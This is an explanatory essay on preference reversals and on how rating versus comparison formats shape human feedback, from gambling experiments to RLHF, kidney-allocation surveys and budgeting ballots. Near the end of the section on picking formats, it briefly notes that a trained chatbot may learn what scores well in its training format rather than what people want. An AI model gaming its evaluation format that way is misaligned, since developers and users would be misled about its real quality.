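Someone who says a bet is worth $4 should take the bet over $3 and take $5 over the bet. Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference* that without this kind of consistency between prices and choices, no set of utilities can represent a person's preferences.

### Choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the assumption with pairs of bets like this one:

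| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | +$3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | +$3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. No money changed hands. The results for six pairs were:

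| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet in about half the pairs, but usually asked a higher price for the riskier one. For 127 of them, this happened with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. They had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these marks were as high when they later priced the other bet higher as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent.

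Random mistakes can't explain the table either. Suppose the students truly prefer the safer bet in a share $p$ of cases, and make independent random mistakes both when they choose and when they set prices. If $a$ and $b$ are the top two cells and $c$ and $d$ the bottom two, then

$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The table gives 0.29, but $p(1-p)$ can't be larger than 0.25. So no value of $p$ fits the data, whatever the rate of mistakes.

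Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different information in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the prize and adjusts it downwards for the risk, but not by enough, while someone choosing has no such starting point. In their second experiment, which used 49 pairs, a larger prize on the riskier bet made people more likely to price it higher but had no effect on choices. A larger possible loss affected choices but not prices. Participants named the most they would pay for each bet instead of a selling price, which made reversals less common but didn't eliminate them.

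In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. The experimenters used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, explained at length why honest prices were best, and reminded the students of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. Even so, six students reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five others sometimes did.

Such answers can cost a person money. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one student had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 three times. His final prices were 400 for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. If he acts on all these answers, someone can sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that one back for 400. He then has no bet and 150 fewer points, and he can repeat the trades.

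The experimenters interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this sequence of trades. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt.

### What Grether and Plott tried

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test with casino patrons in Las Vegas. For one typical pair, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

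In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up 13 possible objections. One was that participants behave oddly when they know psychologists are running the study, so economists ran this one. They also added incentives, allowed people to answer that they were indifferent, and checked whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. Reversals remained common. Other economists then raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participants, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat.

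### Where the reversal comes from

If $S$ is the safer bet, $R$ the riskier one, and $C_S$ and $C_R$ are their prices, procedure invariance turns a reversal into a circle:

$$C_S \sim S \succ R \sim C_R > C_S$$

The person prefers the safer bet to the riskier one but puts a higher price on the riskier one. If they find each bet exactly as good as its price, their preferences go in a circle. Otherwise, at least one price doesn't match their choices.

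Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of money between the two prices. Say someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier bet at $6. The researchers can then ask them to choose between each bet and $5 in cash:

| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| riskier bet | $5 | the preferences go in a circle |
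| $5 | $5 | the riskier bet's price is too high |
| riskier bet | safer bet | the safer bet's price is too low |
| $5 | safer bet | both prices are wrong |

Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals fitted the circular pattern. In nearly two thirds, the only problem was that people had priced the riskier bet too high. "Too high" means only that the price conflicts with the person's choices. The test can't show that the choices are the person's true preferences and the prices a mistake.

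Their explanation was compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature when it's in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars is easier to turn into a price than a probability is. If that is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. In an experiment by Slovic and two colleagues, the reversal rate fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two.

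The effect also occurs in choices that don't involve gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment. But when asked what immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one. A kidney survey could have the same problem if it asked people to value each patient's claim in years of life. People would probably give extra weight to the years a patient stands to gain, and less to dependants or time on the waiting list.

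Choices have a bias of their own, the prominence effect. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until both seemed equally good, and later chose between them. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature, rather than splitting about evenly. Suppose somebody says that patient A's claim would equal B's if A had waited eight years instead of five. If this person cares most about years of life, the effect predicts that they will usually choose B even if A has waited eight years. Weights fitted to pairwise choices may therefore exaggerate the importance of whichever feature people think matters most.

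### Judging options together or one at a time

In the experiments with bets, the two tasks differed in both the type of answer and the number of bets shown. People chose between two bets shown together in one task and priced one bet at a time in the other. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that his assessment of the riskier bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

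The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing options together can be enough to reverse a preference. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one offered $24 for the first or $20 for the second. Everyone answered with a price, so the format of the answer can't explain the difference.

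Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the two dictionaries together lets people judge the number of entries by comparison.

Some features of patients are also hard to judge in isolation. Someone who knows little about transplants can't easily tell whether ten more years of life is a good result, but they immediately understand what it means to have a dependent child. They might rate patient A, who has a dependent child, higher than patient B when they see each patient alone, then choose B when they see that B would gain twice as many years.

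Joint evaluation supplies a standard of comparison, but it can also draw attention to a difference that would hardly matter to somebody who had only one of the options. Separate evaluation is closer to what chatbot users experience, because they usually see one reply. But they may then miss a factual error that a comparison would expose, and the error can still harm them.

### Cleaner air and better cameras

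Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, looked for reversals between improvements in air quality and improvements in consumer goods, which people value in very different ways. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, mentions a better camera and a better video recorder as examples of the improved consumer goods.

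When people chose between an improvement in air quality and an improvement in a consumer good, they favored air quality more than when they stated how much they would pay for each. The results differed even when the choice question was "For which of the two improvements would you pay more?" Both formats then asked about payment, so the subject of the question can't explain the difference.

Irwin and colleagues predicted this from the two effects described above. People generally think clean air is more important than a camera, which favours air quality in a choice. A camera's value is easier to express in dollars because cameras, unlike clean air, have prices. A government that relied on stated prices would tend to spend less on clean air than one that relied on choices, even if both asked the same citizens.

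This study is closer to moral questions than the bets are, because clean air benefits other people too. It also shows why the choice of format can favour one side of a dispute. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes further problems with numerical answers. People often report how important a type of good is without considering how much of it is on offer, and the cost of providing it influences their answers. Direct choices may favour the environment partly because they too measure the importance of a cause rather than the size of the improvement.

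### Ratings and choices of chatbot replies

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, brought the question to AI training. They collected pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Some workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and others saw both replies and picked the better one or answered "equal". The researchers then compared the choices with the order that the ratings implied. Their headline result is that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. The full results for 500 pairs, each judged by several people, are less dramatic:

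| | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: reply 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: reply 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. They gave opposite winners for only 14.2%.

A tie in one format doesn't contradict a winner in the other. Two replies can both deserve a 6 while one is slightly better. NVIDIA's annotators, for example, often preferred one of two replies that they had rated as equally helpful. Averaging several people's ratings and rounding the result can create more ties, since 5.3 and 4.7 both become 5. Bansal and colleagues rounded average ratings this way when they measured agreement between annotators.

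But the 14.2% figure also understates the conflict, because both formats produced a winner on only 41.5% of pairs, and they disagreed on about a third of those. Across all pairs, the formats agreed 40.6% of the time, which isn't much higher than the 33% expected by chance if the ratings were unrelated to the choices and each answer were just as common.

The disagreement may have little to do with the formats, however, because 13 of the 26 workers gave the ratings and the other 13 made the choices. Even workers using the same format often disagreed. When the researchers compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side answered "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and choices in the table above is 63.1%. So ratings agreed with choices about as well as one person's choices agreed with other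 people's.

The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the 63.1% compares two combined answers, while the 62.7% compares a combined answer with a single person's. Combining three people's answers removes some noise, so if format made no difference, the 63.1% would probably be higher. Format may therefore have an effect, but the study doesn't measure its size.

A further test points towards Hsee's explanation. Bansal and colleagues also showed people both replies and asked them to rate each from 1 to 7. The scale was the same as when people rated single replies, but the two sets of ratings implied different orders for 58% of pairs. Again, this figure includes ties and ordinary disagreement.

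The AI results avoid one of these problems, since a single model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave both kinds of answer. Its two answers matched on 42% of pairs and favored opposite replies on 8.9%. (The paper's introduction swaps the human and AI rates of disagreement.) Many of the model's ties arose because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order of the replies. These results are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about how newer models or human annotators behave.

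The format also affected which trained system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 replies. Human judges then compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model, using one format or the other:

| Improvement in win rate over unselected replies | Selected by the ratings model | Selected by the choice model |
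|---|---|---|
| People judged by choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| People judged by rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours systems trained with the same format. The top row supports this for choices, but the 0.7-point difference in the bottom row, on only 553 prompts, is too small to show that ratings favour the ratings model. Still, a developer who evaluated by choosing would conclude that choices make much better training data, while one who evaluated by rating would see hardly any difference.

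### A distorted preference or a new one

These results have two possible explanations. One is that the person has a settled preference and at least one format distorts it, in which case a better question should recover the preference. The other is that the person has no complete preference beforehand and works one out while answering, so the format helps determine the result.

Slovic illustrates the readings with a joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire's view best.

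Market experiments are the best evidence for a settled preference. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), the published version of the later work, compares market and non-market settings to find which conditions matter. Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, as a reduction in reversals. A market alone isn't enough, since reversals still occurred in a 1986 experiment where people traded the bets with each other.

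If experience removes reversals, the original prices may have been beginners' mistakes. The six students who changed an answer after a little persuasion also seem to have recognized a mistake. But people can become consistent without discovering what they wanted all along. A trader who loses money on each reversal can stop the losses by changing either the choice or the price, because any consistent set of answers avoids the penalty.

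Moral surveys also lack the feedback that traders learn from in markets. A trader who pays too much for a bet sees the loss, but a survey participant who gives a kidney to the wrong patient never finds out. Researchers could penalize inconsistent moral answers, but that would teach people to remember their earlier answers.

Changing the format changes what people pay attention to, which is evidence that they construct their preferences as they answer. In an experiment Slovic describes, a program recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet. Those whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said he used two different models for the two tasks and saw no need to change either. Experiments on choice blindness likewise suggest that people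 can form a view while explaining an answer they never gave.

Neither reading fits every case. Nobody needs to construct a preference for $10 over $5, and in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, almost everyone agreed on the easy pairs. In the betting experiment, the two bets in each pair had almost the same average result, so people had little reason to settle on one beforehand. Bansal and colleagues also found that the formats disagreed more often when people had given the replies similar ratings. A reasonable view is that people's settled preferences rule out many answers, and that the format has most influence on the choice among the rest. This is still a concern for moral questions, because a machine most needs guidance in the hard cases, where the format has more effect.

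On the second reading, a survey's designer has more responsibility. Gregory and colleagues compare the designers of environmental surveys to architects, who have to build a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists. A designer who accepts this should give people the relevant facts, let them compare the options and help them think through the trade-offs. The designer also can't claim to have had no influence on the result.

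### Picking a format or reconciling two

Someone who can use only one format should make the question resemble the decision the machine will make. If a hospital program has to choose between two patients, people should see both patients and choose. If it has to decide whether a patient should join the waiting list, people should judge one patient at a time, with enough background to know what ten more years of life means for a transplant patient. This avoids assuming that the answers would stay the same in another format, though they may still be wrong.

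With two formats, the researcher first needs to know how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. Say a person gives their usual answer to a close pair 87% of the time in either format, about the rate for the hard pairs in the kidney study. Even if the usual answer is the same in both formats, the two answers will differ with probability

$$1-(0.87^2+0.13^2)=0.23$$

Disagreement on 23% of close pairs would not be evidence against procedure invariance. Testing for invariance requires the same people to answer in both formats and to repeat some questions in each, which Bansal and colleagues' workers didn't do.

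The direction of the disagreements also matters. Random errors would move some people from A to B and others from B to A. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, reversals in one direction were about 14 times as common as in the other, and in the next two experiments they were about twice and seven times as common. If people keep favouring patients with dependants when they rate and patients with more years to gain when they choose, more data in either format won't resolve the conflict.

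Averaging the two sets of scores gives a result that depends on how the researcher converts ratings and choices to a common scale. It would be better to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, or whether they want to change both. The interviewer should not press for a particular answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic did, arguing with students until most gave in. Some people may decide that both answers are right because the questions were different. For instance, a person can think that patient A deserves a kidney more than most patients do, but that B should get this one.

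If the researcher can't ask people again, they can run the machine's decisions once with each format's scores. The researcher doesn't need to resolve the conflict for cases that come out the same way. For the rest, the machine could ask a person to decide, or the researcher could pick one format and state publicly which decisions that choice affects. Developers can similarly evaluate a trained chatbot in a format they didn't use for training. If the chatbot improves only in the training format, it may have learned what does well in that format, not what people want from a reply.

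## Information, time and effort per answer

Checking one format against another means asking people more questions, and their time and patience are limited. To divide that time well, a researcher needs to know how much each answer can reveal and how much time and effort it takes to give.

### The most an answer can carry

Bits, which active learning uses to pick questions, can also compare formats. If a format allows $M$ different answers, one answer can carry at most $\log_2 M$ bits:

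| Format | Possible answers | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | 2 | 1.0 |
| Choice with an "undecided" option | 3 | 1.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 |
| Choice with a strength from 1 (equal) to 9 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Bid of up to 100 points on A or B | 201 | 7.7 |

An answer reaches this ceiling only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If a researcher expects 90% of people to pick B, a choice carries at most 0.47 bits. On the easy pairs in the kidney study, where over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, a choice carries less than a tenth of a bit.

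### What noise takes away

Mistakes lower the ceiling further. If a person reverses a choice with probability $e$, a forced choice carries at most

$$1-H(e),\qquad H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A pairwise choice with a 15% error rate, close to the rate for the hard kidney pairs, gives 0.39 bits of information, and one with a 30% error rate gives only 0.12 bits. Repeating the question reduces errors slowly. If each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the majority of three answers is still wrong 6% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 3% of the time.

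Random error also reduces the information in ratings and rankings. If a person gives the rating that fits their view half of the time and otherwise lands one step away, and all seven levels are equally common, a rating carries about 1.4 bits, half the maximum. Someone who ranks four patients but orders the middle two at random loses one bit. The ranking then carries 3.6 bits, the same as naming only the best and the worst, so the effort of ordering the middle two is wasted.

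Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, proposed measuring a format by how many bits of preference information it collects per second. They cited research showing that people answer faster on coarse scales such as thumbs up or down, but found that ratings on these scales give users less predictive value. A slower format can still be worthwhile if it increases the information per answer by a larger percentage than the time. Bids, for example, took annotators only 6% to 10% longer than plain choices.

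If every answer takes six seconds, the noisy choice above yields about 4 bits a minute and the noisy rating about 14, so by this measure it is better to ask for a rating.

### Bits about something else

That conclusion would follow only if all the bits were about the person's values. The strict and lenient raters described earlier value the patient in the same way but use different thresholds on a five-point scale. If a researcher doesn't know which of them gave a rating, the rating carries about 0.15 bits about who the rater is. Mood can also change one person's ratings without changing their values, and so can the screen, since tick marks and labels along a slider noticeably shift where people stop it.

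Choices can also carry information that is irrelevant to a person's values. Someone who always picks the patient shown at the top of the screen answers consistently, but each answer reveals only where the patients were displayed.

A written reason has no comparable limit, because a person can always add another sentence. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. On that estimate, "ten extra years matter more than one dependant" carries about 40 bits, more than eight rankings of four patients. But most of those bits reflect the choice of words, and the same point could be worded quite differently. A fairer measure is how much the reason improves the researcher's predictions of the person's judgments in new cases.

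### When comparing beats scoring

The same test works for the other formats when researchers know the right answers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people per task. About half the workers typed a number for each item, such as a person's age. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then compared the typed numbers in pairs and counted how often each group got the order wrong.

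Here are four of the tasks, with the figures from a later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which differ from the earlier ones in places. The last column applies the formula for a noisy choice to each pair, as if all pairs in a task were equally hard:

| Task | Pairs in the wrong order (comparing / scoring) | Median time for the task (comparing / scoring) | Bits per minute (comparing / scoring) |
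|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of 10 people | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 4.3 / 1.5 |
| 16 distances between cities | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| Pitch of 10 piano notes | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s | 0.02 / 0.01 |

Although a score is more detailed than a choice, the errors show that researchers can lose something when they collect scores and turn them into choices. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

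Comparing saved time mainly because it required half as many answers. Workers who compared items seem to have seen each one once, so ten faces made five pairs and needed five answers instead of ten. The numbers of answers in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses the same data, fit this design. Comparing two faces took about 6.2 seconds, and scoring one took 7. Comparing two advertising taglines took about 50 seconds because people had to read both, and scoring one took 34.

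The bits-per-minute figures also understate how much information scores provide. In the table, ten scores count as ordering only five pairs, but they order all 45. Sorting ten faces by comparison takes up to 22 comparisons, even for someone who makes no mistakes. At 6.2 seconds each, that is up to 136 seconds, about twice as long as scoring all ten. Scoring is therefore quicker for getting a rough order of everything, though comparisons are better for settling particular pairs.

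To measure accuracy over a whole list, the team combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time and checked the resulting order against the true one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, orders based on workers' comparisons reached 0.55 for distances, 0.51 for piano notes and 0.28 for spelling. Those based on workers' scores reached only 0.09, 0.30 and 0.13, although scoring took longer.

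The score of 0.09 probably understates what people knew. A worker who orders 80% of pairs correctly should score about 0.6 alone, and five together should do better. One likely cause is that the method in effect averaged the typed numbers, so a single absurd distance could distort the result for all five. Using the median instead might have removed much of the advantage of comparing.

### What the theory leaves open

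Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives smaller errors as answers accumulate. If people give $n$ scores spread evenly over $d$ items, each item gets $n/d$ of them, and averaging leaves a squared error per item of

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of a single score. The error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate. So the choice between formats depends on how noisy single answers are and how widely the items differ, but not on the number of items or answers. Their advice is to try both formats on a few questions with known answers, and to compare if the noise in comparisons is low enough.

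The theory doesn't establish how low that is. In the 2014 paper, the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit, so most practical cases fall between the two.

Moral questions have no known answers for such a trial. Taglines and search results have no right answers either, so the team counted disagreement between workers as error. Workers disagreed less when comparing search results (31% against 35%) but slightly more when comparing taglines (44% against 42%). On a moral question, counting disagreement as error would mean treating a minority's view as a mistake. Repeating questions to the same person would be a better test.

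*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* reports stronger evidence of a difference between choices and converted scores on the more subjective tasks, including search results and taglines. This suggests that results about city distances may not carry over to values, although the tasks also had different numbers of answers, which affects the strength of the evidence.

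### Ten paintings and three kinds of rating

Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, studied a matter of taste. They had 600 online workers judge ten popular paintings in three ways: choosing in all 45 pairs, giving one to five stars, and magnitude estimation, in which people may use any positive whole number. Groups of 100 did the three tasks in different orders. Each worker then saw the three rankings that their own answers implied, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each reflected their preferences:

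| Format | Answers needed | Average rating of the resulting ranking, out of 5 | Workers who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 45 | 4.30 | 243 |
| Stars | 10 | 3.89 | 107 |
| Magnitude | 10 | 3.74 | 98 |

The last column leaves out workers whose top rating was a tie. Workers tended to favour the ranking from whichever task they had done last, but the pairwise ranking got the most votes in every group.

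Star ratings were at a disadvantage in this test because ten paintings can't all get different ratings on a five-point scale, so part of any strict ranking made from them is arbitrary. Ten star ratings can carry up to 23 bits, slightly more than the 22 bits in a complete ranking of ten, but they can't express a complete ranking. The test also used four and a half times as many pairwise choices as ratings. Still, it shows that people recognize their preferences in a ranking built from choices, which is a more relevant test for values than accuracy about city distances.

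All 45 choices together took longer than either of the other tasks, but magnitude estimation was clearly the slowest per question. Many workers wrote that settling on a scale and adjusting it was hard because they had to remember all their earlier numbers. Magnitude estimation could carry the most information per answer of the three formats, since the numbers are unlimited, but it produced the least popular rankings.

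### Choosing pairs instead of formats

Researchers who use comparisons can save time by choosing the pairs well. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgments of 100 items whose scores were drawn from a bell curve. The usual approach in RLHF is to compare random pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model. Their best alternative uses the results of each round to choose the next round's pairs, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

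The tournament needed just under 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. At six seconds per comparison, that is about 4 hours of human work instead of 29. (The paper also says that the tournament used nine times less data than comparing all 4,950 pairs, which would mean about 550 comparisons. That doesn't fit the figure of 2,500.)

Savings in practice would probably be smaller than in the simulation. The rule for choosing pairs is labelled information gain, but it actually picks the pairs closest to a tie, which can waste questions. People also take longer to judge close pairs, while the simulation counted every comparison as equal work. The tournament's next questions can't be written until each round's answers are in, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance and send them to many annotators at once.

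### Ballots for a city budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Some cities have residents approve a fixed number of projects. Others could ask residents to rank the projects, divide points among them or choose the ones they want within a budget.

In 2023, Roy Fairstein, Gerdus Benadè and Kobi Gal reported on an experiment in which 1,800 people voted in four such elections. Approving a fixed number of projects gave voters the best experience. The ballot format strongly affected which projects won when the counting rule funded the most popular projects until the money ran out, but it made little difference under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support.

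Approving 5 of 20 projects can convey at most 14 bits of information, while ranking all 20 can convey 61. If the city would fund nearly the same projects either way, the other 47 bits take effort from voters but have little effect on the decision. A developer who only needs people's answers to choose between a few candidate rules for a chatbot could check for this in a pilot study by asking for full rankings and testing whether a shorter ballot would have led to the same choice.

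### One model for ratings and comparisons

Ratings give a rough overview quickly and comparisons settle close cases, so a survey could use both. A program then has to combine two kinds of answer. Fageot and colleagues do this with a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with the estimated neutral level described earlier:

$$P(r)\propto f(r)\,e^{\,r(\theta_B-\theta_A)}\qquad\qquad P(t)\propto g(t)\,e^{\,t(\theta_A-\theta_0)}$$

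Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the utilities of the two options, and $\theta_0$ is the neutral level, or threshold. The comparison $r$ is positive if the person prefers B, and the rating $t$ is positive if they judge A favourably. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how common each answer would be if the two sides were equal.

If the only answers are +1 and −1, and they are equally common when the two sides are equal, both formulas become the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. If option A is 0.5 above the threshold, it then gets a thumbs up 73% of the time. If B is 0.5 above A, B gets a thumbs up 88% of the time. A comparison between A and B therefore affects the rating the program predicts for B, even if nobody has rated B.

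The model has only one threshold, so it can't tell strict raters from lenient ones.

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on synthetic data with 100 options. When ratings and comparisons took equal effort and every option mattered equally, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of the two. The researchers then looked for conditions that favour a mixture, using a test in which comparisons took three or eight times as much effort as ratings, errors about the best options counted for much more, and a few options were far better than the rest. The program also used the ratings to choose which options to compare, favouring those that seemed good.

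Under these conditions, mixing the two formats worked best. In one test with a budget of 100,000 units, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well.

That budget would allow a thousand ratings of each option, and the authors concede that collecting even several independent ratings of one option from the same user is unrealistic. In the comparison-only condition, pairs were chosen at random because there were no ratings to guide the choice. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing better pairs rather than from combining formats.

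### Finding the best few options

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a program that decides after each answer whether to ask for a rating or a comparison. It is meant for choosing a few winners from a long list on a small budget:

1. The program estimates each option's utility and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It sets a cutoff so that the expected number of options above it equals the number of winners.
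3. For every possible question, it calculates how much the answer should reduce the expected error around the cutoff, and divides this by the question's cost. It asks the question with the highest result.
4. Near the end of the budget, it switches to questions whose answers could immediately change the selection.

An early version of the method overvalued ratings because it counted what they reveal about how good the options are on average. This information reduces uncertainty but doesn't help to pick the best options, since raising every option's utility by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Goldberger and Rudi corrected the program to ignore this information.

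In their simulations, a thumbs up or down was correct 75% of the time and cost 1 unit, while a comparison was correct 85% of the time and cost 2 or 3. The formula for noisy choices gives a rough idea of what each is worth:

| Question | Bits | Cost | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Comparison | 0.39 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Comparison | 0.39 | 3 | 0.13 |

Ratings alone did badly in Goldberger and Rudi's tests. The average loss in total utility from picking the wrong winners was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with their method. Based only on the bits gained for the effort, ratings should have done about as well as comparisons at the lower effort level assumed for a comparison, and better at the higher one. But ratings can't separate several good options that all get a thumbs up, however little effort they take.

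Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison took 2 units. When each took 3, the loss grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture.

With 40 options and two winners, the program used most of the first half of the budget for ratings and gradually moved to comparisons near the cutoff. A simpler schedule, with only ratings in the first half and only comparisons in the second, did almost as well. The flexible method beat it by up to 29% in 22 of 24 settings, and there was no clear difference in the other two. Both versions used the same program to decide which options to ask about, so the result doesn't show that a schedule planned entirely by hand would work as well.

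The accuracies are assumptions, not measurements of human evaluators. When the simulated evaluators were more accurate than the program assumed, its loss in the two largest tests was 41% and 74% higher than with the correct settings. It assigned high confidence too early to options with several good ratings, and started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others.

### Ten minutes and 48 patients

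Suppose a researcher has ten minutes to learn which six of 48 patients one person thinks have the strongest claims to a kidney. Assume that a rating takes 5 seconds and a comparison between two strong candidates takes 8 seconds. Comparing every pair would take 1,128 questions and two and a half hours.

Ten minutes would allow 75 random comparisons. Each patient would appear in about three of them, and only about three of the 75 would involve two of the ten strongest patients. Here is a better plan:

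| Step | Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate all 48 patients from 1 to 7 | 48 | 4 minutes |
| Compare the ten highest-rated patients with each other | 45 | 6 minutes |

Suppose three patients get a 7 and seven get a 6. The three with a 7 are probably among the best six, so the researcher needs to find three more among the other seven. Comparing the patients who got a 7 with each other wouldn't affect the selection, so the researcher can skip those three questions and ask about the closest pair at the cutoff two more times instead. If each answer about that pair has an independent 15% chance of being reversed, the majority of the three answers will be wrong 6% of the time.

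The plan is weakest at the rating stage. If rating errors are as common as in the earlier example, a patient who merits a 6 will get a 5 a quarter of the time and be left out of the comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi's program can return to ratings when its estimates are uncertain. A simpler safeguard is to show the rater all the patients who got a 5 and ask whether any belong in the leading group, though this may take an extra minute.

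Combining the two kinds of answer in one model also assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same utilities. The experiments on preference reversals give good reason to doubt this, and the researcher can check it under this plan. Of the 45 pairs, 21 match a patient rated 7 with one rated 6. Because both formats are noisy, the patients rated 6 should win some of these pairs. If they win most of them, particularly if the winners share a feature such as more years to gain, the person answering is judging by different standards in the two formats. The researcher should then ask the person which standard to use before calculating combined scores.
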